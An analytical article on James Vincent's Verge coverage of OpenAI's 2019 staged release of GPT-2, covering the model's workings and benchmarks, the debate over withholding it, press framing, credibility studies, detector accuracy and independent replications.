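# James Vincent's reporting on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

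## What OpenAI withheld in February 2019 and how Vincent first reported it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an AI research lab in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and other deceptive writing. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before, and other researchers soon accused OpenAI of staging a media stunt. OpenAI released the model in stages, finishing in November 2019.

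James Vincent covered GPT-2's staged release for The Verge, a technology news site. Talking Biz News reported when he left that he had worked there for nine years, writing about AI. Science Friday describes him as a former senior editor of the site and the author of *Beyond Measure*, a book about systems of measurement. He has since written about technology hype itself, reporting on the inflated promises of humanoid robots for the December 2025 issue of Harper's Magazine.

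### How GPT-2 works

OpenAI trained four models of the same design. The smallest has 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest has about 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest model, but OpenAI soon used it for all four.

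The model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list of 50,257. Given up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text, it computes a probability for every token on the list as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. To write, the program picks one token at random from the most likely candidates (the top forty, for many of the samples in the paper), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure checks the result against the facts, so the program will continue a headline about an event that never happened as it would any other, with quotations and statistics to match.

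OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from web pages that users of Reddit, a link-sharing site, had linked to. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

Nobody trained GPT-2 to translate or summarise. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn such tasks anyway, because web pages contain examples of them, such as a French quotation followed by its English translation. They tested this "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the task, by writing prompts whose natural continuation was the right answer. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. For a translation, they listed pairs of sentences joined by equals signs and left the last pair unfinished.

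This worked to some extent. The summaries scored 21.4 on an average of the usual measures of overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:" cue, the score fell by 6.4 points. In translation from French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The best system that had also learned without paired translations scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages and later found only 10 megabytes of French in the data. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly. Alec Radford said he got 17 out of 100 when he tried the same quiz. The paper concludes that, for practical purposes, zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

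The results were stronger on tests that stay close to plain prediction. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement itself, set these beside the previous records and the human scores:

| Test | Task | GPT-2 | Previous record | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
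| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Choose the missing word from ten | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |

The Winograd set has only 273 questions, and Radford and colleagues explain that the LAMBADA score was 52.7% until they added a filter to rule out very common words as answers. Still, the main scientific news was that one model had beaten the records on several tests without being trained for any of them.

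OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on subjects widely discussed online, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but did poorly on technical or obscure ones. The lab also listed typical failures: repetition, abrupt changes of topic, and errors about the physical world, such as fires burning under water.

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI published the paper, the smallest of the four models, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the three larger models. The weights, which are the trained values of a model's parameters, matter most here. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model immediately, while someone with only the data and the training code would first have to pay to train it.

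The public model was considerably weaker than the full one. It had about a thirteenth of the parameters, no more than OpenAI's 2018 model, GPT, and scored 46% on the LAMBADA benchmark, compared with 63% for the full model.

OpenAI named four misuses that it could imagine:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into handing over passwords

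OpenAI's own verb, "imagine", is accurate, because the announcement contains no case of anyone misusing a language model. The closest it comes to a demonstration is a remark that the lab could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a chosen set of texts) on Amazon reviews and then have it write reviews with a given star rating.

OpenAI called both its decision and the public discussion of it an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model and publish it, so its argument did not depend on keeping the technique secret permanently. Withholding was meant to limit how many could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish, as biotechnology and cybersecurity had long done. OpenAI promised to return to the question publicly after six months.

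### Vincent's article of 14 February

*OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019), published on the day of the announcement, began with an essay on recycling that the model had written. David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Vincent the team had asked the model to argue that recycling is bad for the world. Luan called the result "really competent, really well-reasoned" and said it was good enough for a decent score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Vincent added that Luan and his colleagues stressed the essay was a bit of a fluke, and that Dario Amodei, the lab's research director, said such a result came only "a small fraction of the time".

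The eight samples in OpenAI's announcement included an essay against recycling, presumably the one Luan had in mind, which took 25 tries. The essay claims that recycling contributes to obesity and heart disease and tells the reader to "get back to basics and get back to basics". About halfway through, it switches to the manufacture of paper, which it says all of us need. The essay is fluent, but calling it "well-reasoned" is generous. Amodei's caveat holds up better. Only one other sample, an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, needed as many attempts, and three came out right the first time. The caveat was not widely repeated, though. Boing Boing's *This AI is so good at writing* (2019) used the recycling essay as its example of how good the model was.

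Vincent wrote that GPT-2's output was usually easy to recognise as non-human, strayed off topic and lacked overall coherence, whereas OpenAI wrote that its samples felt close to human quality and stayed coherent for a page or more. He was impressed that a single system could attempt so many tasks, but made clear that it did each of them worse than a specialised program. He quoted Amodei making the same point about translation. Ani Kembhavi, a researcher at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told him that a score of 56% on some task "doesn't look so good" in the real world. Vincent also noticed that GPT-2 tended to insert the word "ADVERTISEMENT" between the paragraphs of its news stories, which he attributed to the web pages in its training data.

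Vincent then turned to the dangers. GPT-2 had learned some translation without anyone intending it, and he asked what else it had learned. OpenAI's researchers admitted that they could not fully answer. The Verge, one of several publications with temporary access to the model, tested it with the antisemitic claim that Jews control the media. GPT-2's continuation extended the claim to the universities and the world economy, and cited a book by Joseph Goebbels and the Hitler Youth as its authority.

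This test is the most valuable part of the article because it is the only evidence that did not come from OpenAI. It confirmed that the model would continue hateful text. It is weak evidence for the larger fear, persuasive propaganda, because the output gave Goebbels as its source, which a competent propagandist would not do. Vincent printed one output and did not mention how many The Verge had generated.

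Vincent wrote that in the wrong hands GPT-2 could be "an automated trolling machine", and that if the technology improved, states that already employed thousands of online propagandists, such as Russia and Saudi Arabia, could scale up their efforts overnight. He also claimed, too strongly, that none of the text was copied, which would make it harder to filter. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), which also rested on direct tests of the model, found that some of the output clearly seemed to come from existing news stories.

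Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, warned Vincent that somebody would eventually use synthetic media to poison online discussion "by filling it with coherent nonsense", until real people could no longer have real conversations. Vincent cited pornographic deepfakes as a precedent. These videos, which paste a person's face onto another body without consent, had become possible only because researchers first released the underlying techniques as open-source software. Clark granted that language models were less mature than deepfakes, but thought them close enough to justify caution.

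The precedent is the article's best argument for withholding, but it works only if withholding would have kept the technique from others or usefully delayed its spread. Vincent left out OpenAI's admission that others could rebuild GPT-2, which belonged at this point in the article.

Jeremy Howard was the last person in the article to voice concern. He co-founded the AI research group fast.ai and had built similar models, but had no part in GPT-2. Vincent introduced him as agreeing with Clark. Howard said the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". He shared the fear, and perhaps the wish to talk about it early, but he said nothing in the article about whether OpenAI should withhold the model.

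### Errors, omissions and balance

Vincent got one detail of the training data wrong. He wrote that OpenAI had collected "the most upvoted links" on Reddit, some 8 million in the end, but OpenAI took every outbound link with at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of users' votes. That threshold was low enough to exclude little more than links that nobody liked. Radford and colleagues report 45 million links, and the 8 million are the documents left after they removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. Lee (2019), in *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI*, a BBC News report from the following day, gave the threshold correctly. Vincent's error is small, but it makes the data sound more selective than it was, in an article that also attributes the model's readiness to produce abuse to its having learned from the internet.

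His account of what OpenAI withheld has a more serious gap. Vincent wrote that the lab would not share the dataset or all of the code, but he did not mention the weights, which were the central issue, or the small model and paper that OpenAI did publish. A reader could conclude that outsiders had nothing to examine. MIT Technology Review mentioned both the paper and the simplified public version in a shorter article on the same day. Vincent also omitted that OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was unsure whether it was right.

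Vincent's article showed that GPT-2 did not write well most of the time, but it gave only one side of the decision to withhold the model. Vincent quoted four people from OpenAI and two from outside, Howard and Kembhavi, and none of the six questioned the policy or doubted the danger. The deadline only partly explains this, since MIT Technology Review managed to include Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who was less worried about misinformation and said, "You don't need AI to create fake news." Lee, who had an extra day, sought independent views and found several researchers who disliked OpenAI's style, including Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, who said the lab produced "a lot of parlour tricks". Even Recht thought it very important that AI researchers consider the consequences of their work, and neither he nor Socher told the reporters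 that OpenAI should have released the full model.

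## Was the caution justified or was it publicity?

Vincent's follow-up, *AI researchers debate the ethics of sharing potentially harmful programs* (Vincent, 2019), published the following week, focuses on the critics missing from his launch article. By then many researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger, and some were joking that they too had made a breakthrough but could not share it. Vincent also filled the main gap in his earlier article by reporting that OpenAI had published a paper and a much smaller model, and that OpenAI and outside experts agreed GPT-2 was a brilliant execution of known methods rather than a breakthrough.

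Vincent reported complaints that OpenAI had shut out other researchers, overstated the threat, and done too little to restrain the press. He relied mainly on two outsiders. Anima Anandkumar was a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, though she stressed that she spoke for herself. Delip Rao was a specialist in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI research scientist who studied AI's effects on society, responded to the criticism by email.

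### Whom the decision shut out

Anandkumar told Vincent that OpenAI had "put academics at a big disadvantage". Models like GPT-2 need expensive computing and large datasets, so if the labs that can afford to build them stop sharing, everyone else falls behind. In a live debate covered by VentureBeat, she added that this hurt students and academics in marginalised communities most, because they have the fewest resources.

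The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, worried that if a respected lab like OpenAI withheld its work, others could do the same. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep code and data to themselves, and the expectation that researchers publish is one of the few pressures against doing so. The EFF cited the benefits of openness in the case of BERT, a language model that Google had released in full less than six months earlier and that had already led to a great deal of new research. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the AI magazine The Gradient, also raised a scientific problem. OpenAI had neither fine-tuned GPT-2 nor compared it directly with BERT, so it was not obvious that GPT-2 was the better model, and outsiders could not check.

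Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of this drawback and might invite more people to test the model. In May 2019 OpenAI gave selected partners in AI and security the two largest models and published large collections of sample texts from all four models. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later credited this sharing with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives to big institutions. But the sharing reduced that advantage only for groups that OpenAI had chosen, and they had waited almost three months.

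The number of people the decision shut out depended on the cost of rebuilding GPT-2. Howard, the fast.ai co-founder whom Vincent had quoted at the launch, estimated it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors (GPUs) in a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 GPUs for the same period. Amazon rented out servers with eight GPUs for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost roughly $50,000. Howard doubled this to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and do it for about $20,000.

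These figures are rough, because Howard accounted for the increase in parameters but not in training data, which had also grown more than tenfold. He also wrote that OpenAI had made its code available, when it had withheld the training code. But the argument depends only on the order of magnitude, since a government could easily find $100,000 but most doctoral students could not.

### How dangerous the model was

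Rao had practical objections to the supposed danger. People who produce fake news mostly copy and paste from other stories, so poor prose rarely holds them back. "You don't need fancy machine learning for that," Rao told Vincent. Besides the text, spam filters look at signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity, so a spammer gains little by writing better.

Both points are good, but they apply less to astroturfing, which means faking public support by posting under many names. Eric Zelikman's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to Zhang in the same magazine, explained why copied posts fail there. Fake posts in favour of ending the US net-neutrality rules had followed almost identical formats, which gave them away. Writing thousands of different posts by hand is slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce them immediately. Its tendency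 to lose coherence hardly matters in a short comment. Rao's point about filters still partly applies, because an astroturfer needs believable accounts as well as varied text. Zelikman accepted that checks on identity and activity should help, at least for a while.

Zhang thought the writing was too poor to be useful to anyone malicious. In OpenAI's sample about English-speaking unicorns, the model names the animals after their distinctive horn and then says they have four horns. Zhang also noticed that an absurd prompt makes absurd output look more natural than it is. But Zhang had linked to the wrong page of unedited samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction conceding that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones. On quality, Zelikman argued that fake news had never needed to be consistent and only has to repeat roughly what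 its headline claims.

Most of the critics thought the risk was real. Anandkumar called automated spam and misinformation "a real threat". The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton had believed in it since 2015, after training a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. Lipton's post, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), is presumably the source of the phrase "mass hysteria", which Vincent quoted without attribution. Lipton complained that GPT-2 was ordinary science, the sort of advance that any of dozens of strong labs might produce within a month or two. If so, OpenAI gained nothing by withholding it. The dispute was therefore mostly about how much GPT-2 added to a risk that both sides accepted.

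Rao and the EFF were right that OpenAI had offered very little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. Rao said the lab had not "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous", and the EFF described the published case as a bullet-point list of general risks. Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts. The announcement thanks eleven people for comments on a draft, including the law professor Ryan Calo and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe, but several of the eleven worked at OpenAI, and the lab published none of their reasoning. Comments on a draft are also a poor substitute for testing whether the model helps propagandists.

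### What a delay could achieve

Anandkumar also asked whom the decision would stop. Most academics could not afford to rebuild GPT-2, but any determined and well-funded group could, including states that run propaganda campaigns online. Zelikman, who supported OpenAI, and Howard both conceded the point. Howard thought the most likely misuse was a foreign power spending the $100,000 to escalate an existing disinformation campaign.

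Withholding the model may still have been useful. Clark had compared GPT-2 with deepfakes, which had spread because individuals around the world picked up free software. People without $100,000 can also harass, impersonate and defraud others. OpenAI wanted only to gain time, and Howard expected it to gain at least a couple of months.

The value of a few extra months depends on what people can do with them. Howard compared an unannounced release to a zero-day attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. Security researchers try to prevent such attacks through responsible disclosure, which means telling the software's developers about a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI had described its own decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

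The EFF rejected the comparison with computer security. A vendor can repair a software flaw, but nobody can patch a society that believes fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. The EFF concluded that no period of secrecy would reduce the risk. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also thought the analogy was poor but drew nearly the opposite lesson. They argued that openness probably does less for security in AI than in computer security, so AI researchers are right to think hard about what they share. Announcing a problem that has no quick fix will not produce one. Dafoe had commented on OpenAI's draft, though this does not affect the argument.

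The EFF went too far, because a delay can help. It can give websites time to tighten their checks on accounts, researchers time to build detectors (programs that classify a text as human or synthetic), and readers time to learn to be suspicious. But the people doing this work may need the model too. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify it and push back, and that this would work better with many people involved. He was torn between the risks of earlier misuse and weaker defences, and wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

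Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed date. Zelikman preferred no date, partly because an open-ended refusal would put more pressure on lawmakers, but was willing to let some non-profit institutions use the model under contract. If OpenAI had made a similar arrangement in February, giving researchers working on defenses the full model from the start, it would have kept most of the benefit of waiting and answered much of the criticism. OpenAI adopted something close to this in May.

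### Brundage's two defences

Brundage gave Vincent two other reasons for caution. One was that release is "irreversible". OpenAI could publish the model later but could not take it back once published, so when in doubt it made sense to wait. That reasoning is sound, but it applies to every model. To justify singling out GPT-2, OpenAI had to show that serious harm was reasonably likely, and Rao had found no evidence of that.

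The other was that OpenAI had meant to warn about increasingly powerful text generators in general as well as about GPT-2. Brundage admitted that "we should have been more precise on that distinction". The announcement does conflate the two, giving concerns about "large language models" as the reason for withholding one model. The general warning could be correct even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless. Jack Clark later made a similar point about timing. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the date right.

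The general warning is a better reason to rehearse a cautious release than to fear GPT-2. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI judged the decision mostly by whether it would help the lab handle such problems in future, and thought it had. Zelikman called GPT-2 "a good toy example" that the field could use to work out its rules before the stakes rose. Anandkumar and the EFF objected to using GPT-2 this way because they feared that other labs would learn to stop publishing. The disagreement was about release norms, the shared expectations about what developers should publish and when, so no test of GPT-2 could settle it.

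### Where "too dangerous" came from

Rao complained to Vincent that "the words 'too dangerous' were casually thrown out". Those words do not appear in OpenAI's announcement, in which the company cites "concerns about malicious applications" and admits to doubts about the decision. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later made the same comparison and called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release to the public" overwrought.

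The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". This is a fair paraphrase, since OpenAI withheld the model for fear of misuse and was unsure whether it should. The Independent's headline the day after the launch, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), was almost the same but left out "may be". Wired published "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", which didn't attribute the claim to anyone. Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* pointed out at the time that the wording was Wired's interpretation of OpenAI's statements. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* presented the phrase as a boast by the company.

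Journalists could cover the launch without using the phrase. MIT Technology Review's headline warned of mass-produced fake news, while Vincent's described an AI that "writes, translates, and slanders". Vincent's is the least alarming of these headlines, although "slanders" is an odd word for what a program that predicts words does.

In the follow-up, Vincent treated "too dangerous to release" as the media's angle and reported critics' view that it obscured the real threat. But he also quoted Rao's remark without explaining that OpenAI's announcement had not used that phrase. Brundage came closest to correcting this when he asked people to distinguish "what we said from what others said".

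Nine months later the distinction had disappeared. Vincent's November 2019 article on the full release was headlined *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*. He quoted Rao's remark again and reported that many experts had accused OpenAI of creating unnecessary hype, but the headline attributed the most hyped phrase of the affair to OpenAI. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be his. The attribution was still circulating in April 2026, when a user of a link-sharing site posted an old Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026).

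### The embargo and The Verge's part in it

Rao thought OpenAI had "primed" the press with its own narrative, and blamed the embargo in particular. Under an embargo, reporters receive news early and agree to publish at a set time. According to The Next Web, OpenAI sent selected journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems. The site thought OpenAI should have kept the two stories separate.

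Embargoes are routine, and this one gave reporters a chance to try the model before writing about it. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had warned reporters about the model's failures and hoped they would find more themselves, which they did, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined". Giving journalists access ahead of academics was a stranger choice. The language researcher Matt Gardner wrote on Twitter that no researchers Gardner knew of had seen the large model. A reporter seeking an independent judgement of it before the deadline would therefore have struggled to find anyone who had used it. This may partly explain why Vincent's launch article contained no criticism of the policy.

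Vincent disclosed The Verge's early access at the launch, but he did not mention it in the follow-up, though he described the embargo and quoted Brundage on what journalists had done with the program. Someone who read only the second article would assume that Rao was complaining about other people's coverage. A one-sentence disclosure would have prevented this. VentureBeat disclosed its access in the headline of its launch story. In Vincent's favour, he did not soften the complaint, and he reported that researchers blamed journalists as well as OpenAI.

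In his post, Howard praised The Verge's launch coverage as "thoughtful and thorough" but did not mention that Vincent had quoted him in it. His praise therefore carries less weight than it would from someone Vincent had not quoted.

The follow-up is also unbalanced, in the opposite direction from the launch article, because only Brundage defends OpenAI in it. Howard's post, which took both sides seriously, had been online since 15 February. Calo also supported the decision. *This AI is so good at writing* reports his argument that convincing text combined with computer-generated faces could let bots pass as people in online discussions. But Calo had commented on OpenAI's draft, so he was not fully independent either.

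### Whether OpenAI wanted the attention

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt. The charge is both that OpenAI wanted attention and that it used the danger as an excuse to get it.

OpenAI clearly wanted attention. It briefed journalists in advance, chose its most impressive samples and, as Lipton noted with some scorn, decorated the announcement with an animation of dancing text. The section explaining why the model had to stay private ends with a notice that the lab is hiring. Vincent contrasted OpenAI with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. In November 2018 it had adopted a policy of keeping its research private unless it explicitly decided otherwise. OpenAI could have kept GPT-2 private in the same way, but it wanted other people to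 discuss the decision, and said so in the announcement.

Publicity also had a legitimate use. Zhang argued that technologies of deception lose most of their power once people know about them, as happened with Photoshop, and that the best protection is to make their abilities as widely known as possible. Zhang meant this as a reason to release GPT-2, but it is also a defence of publicising it. Howard had been warning about language models for some time and found that the wider community paid attention only when OpenAI demonstrated one. But the benefit depends on people learning something true, and The Next Web feared that the headlines had given the public a less accurate idea of what AI could do.

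The evidence that the danger was only an excuse is much weaker. Almost a year before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), six months before the launch, Clark acknowledged that selective openness would "definitely" set research back but said the setback was worth accepting. Even Lipton, who suspected OpenAI of orchestrating the coverage and thought it had a habit of promoting immature work, found it plausible that the fake articles had worried the researchers.

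OpenAI could have sincerely overrated the danger, since a lab that attracts attention and recruits by describing its work as powerful has an incentive to do so. That incentive made an independent assessment of the full model more important, but OpenAI had not published one when it asked the public to take its concerns seriously.

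## Whether the feared misuse appeared

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. Its early posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller models than its later posts did.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Count in early posts | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample texts from all four models |
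| August | 774 million | 762 million | A technical report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's output |

The February announcement contained no such timetable. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) pointed out. That month, OpenAI also listed what it had considered before releasing a larger model, which included how easily people could get coherent text out of the model, how much human help that took, how soon others would probably build and publish something similar, any signs of real misuse, and the demand for legitimate uses. It set no thresholds for these criteria, so outsiders could not check whether a stage had gone well enough to justify the next.

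Vincent's article of 13 May, *Use this cutting-edge AI text generator to write stories, poems, news articles*, introduced TalkToTransformer, a website built by the Canadian engineer Adam King, where anyone could type a few words and have a released version of GPT-2 continue them. Vincent found the model very flexible but noticed that characters in its stories came and went at random. He recommended the site as the best way to learn the model's potential and its limits. This was useful advice because readers could now count the failures themselves instead of relying on samples chosen by OpenAI or a reporter. But Vincent did not mention misuse or the larger model OpenAI had just published. He also implied that only selected scientists and journalists had previously had access to the technology, although the smallest model had been public since February.

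### How convincing the text was

OpenAI asked outside partners to study the misuse it had imagined in February, and two of them produced the main evidence.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. Kreps and McCain later published the full study with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), and its appendix explains the method. They recruited about 500 people per round on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated the credibility of one text, either a real Times report on North Korea's protest at the seizure of a cargo ship or GPT-2's continuation of that report's opening.

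The researchers wanted to imitate a propagandist with some time and good English, so they selected the synthetic texts by hand, discarding stories with bad grammar, factual errors or sudden changes of subject. The 72% therefore applies to GPT-2's output after human selection. It also probably applies to the medium model, since the only round that included the Times article seems to have used that one. That round had about 125 readers for each text.

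The selection was less strict than it sounds. The researchers cite two stories as examples of the errors they had filtered out, one that called the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a nonexistent committee and another that explained "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But both stories appear in the same appendix among the three medium-model texts that respondents read. The third quotes an ambassador on North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". The medium model's average credibility score was still 6.07 out of 10. Many respondents must have judged whether the text looked like a news report without paying much attention to what it said. This supports Zelikman's claim that fake news does not need to be consistent, but it also makes the score a poor measure of how well a model writes.

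The 774-million model scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In November OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. In August it had said that the Cornell findings made it more cautious. The November reasoning holds for that release, because the third model was already public and the fourth added only the difference between them. But a lab could use the same reasoning to justify releasing almost anything if it made the stages small enough. The larger increase, 0.65 points, had come with the August model. According to the appendix's description of the method, the researchers surveyed readers about that model on 9 September, after its release, though a table in the appendix gives 10 August. The survey rounds also used different prompts, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

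Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) came closest to measuring the harm OpenAI feared. In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, they found that people were largely unable to tell synthetic news from human news, but that reading the synthetic news did little to change their views on policy. The experiment tested single stories, whereas a propaganda campaign repeats its message for months.

The other partner was a centre for the study of terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each, but they did not find an extremist group using GPT-2 this way. The institute expects language models to become one of the main tools of extremist propaganda, reasoning that radical groups tend to adopt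 new information technology early.

### Why 95% accuracy is too low

OpenAI also built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. The detector caught about 95% of the synthetic text, but the conditions were favourable because OpenAI knew which model had written it. Accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 picked its words, and OpenAI's earlier research suggested that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its output harder to detect.

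In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The reason is that most posts are written by people, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are synthetic and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. In general, if p is the share of synthetic posts and a is the detector's accuracy,

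share of flags that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

At 99.9% accuracy the detector flags 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones, and about 91% of its flags are correct.

OpenAI concluded that detectors would have to be combined with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as who posted a text and when. Vincent's article of 7 November reported the 95% figure and OpenAI's view that it was too low. It mentioned only one of these remedies, human judges, adding that content moderation often relies on them anyway. Human judges are probably the weakest of the three. In the example, they would have to read 59,000 posts to find the 9,500 written by machine, and the Cornell study suggests that they could not tell which were which. Metadata, which Rao had stressed in February, is more promising.

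### Others rebuild the model

OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to try. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, describes about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money, and roughly a week on a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips, which a Google research programme provided free. Leahy had never worked with this kind of model, and planned to publish the replica on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

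The model turned out to be poor. With OpenAI's help, Leahy measured its perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text, so that lower is better. In Leahy's *Addendum* the scores were:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his replica of GPT-2 wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, and he decided not to publish it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model. Howard's cost estimate had left out the difficulty of matching OpenAI's training setup. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed the paper closely, but small differences in the setup still ruined the result.

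Two master's students at Brown University did much better in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no experience with language modelling either. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Google again donated the computing, worth about $50,000, which matches Howard's first figure. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the tests, and they published the weights. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset the students had assembled almost 500,000 times a month four years later.

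From late August, anyone could download a model of about the same size and quality as the one OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI had gained roughly six months, while Howard had thought it would gain at least a couple. It gained that time partly because others held back. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized version.

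Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 are the best tools for identifying their own output. His claim about detection is plausible, and OpenAI also gave detecting GPT-2's output as its reason for publishing the full model's weights in November. It is harder to judge whether withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than replication. Several researchers outside OpenAI's partnerships had started work on detection by August, using what was available.

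Anyone can now afford to build a model like GPT-2. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, based on using 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 he trained a model in about three hours, for $73, that did slightly better than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

### "No strong evidence of misuse"

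When OpenAI published the full model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions and no actual cases. Vincent put OpenAI's phrase under his headline, but went a little further in the text, writing that the lab's fears of mass-produced spam had "not yet come to pass". OpenAI had said only that it had not seen this happen, and had acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

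OpenAI was badly placed to see misuse. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2's weights could run the model on their own computer, where OpenAI could not see what they wrote with it. OpenAI's detector also could not reliably find GPT-2's output on a social network.

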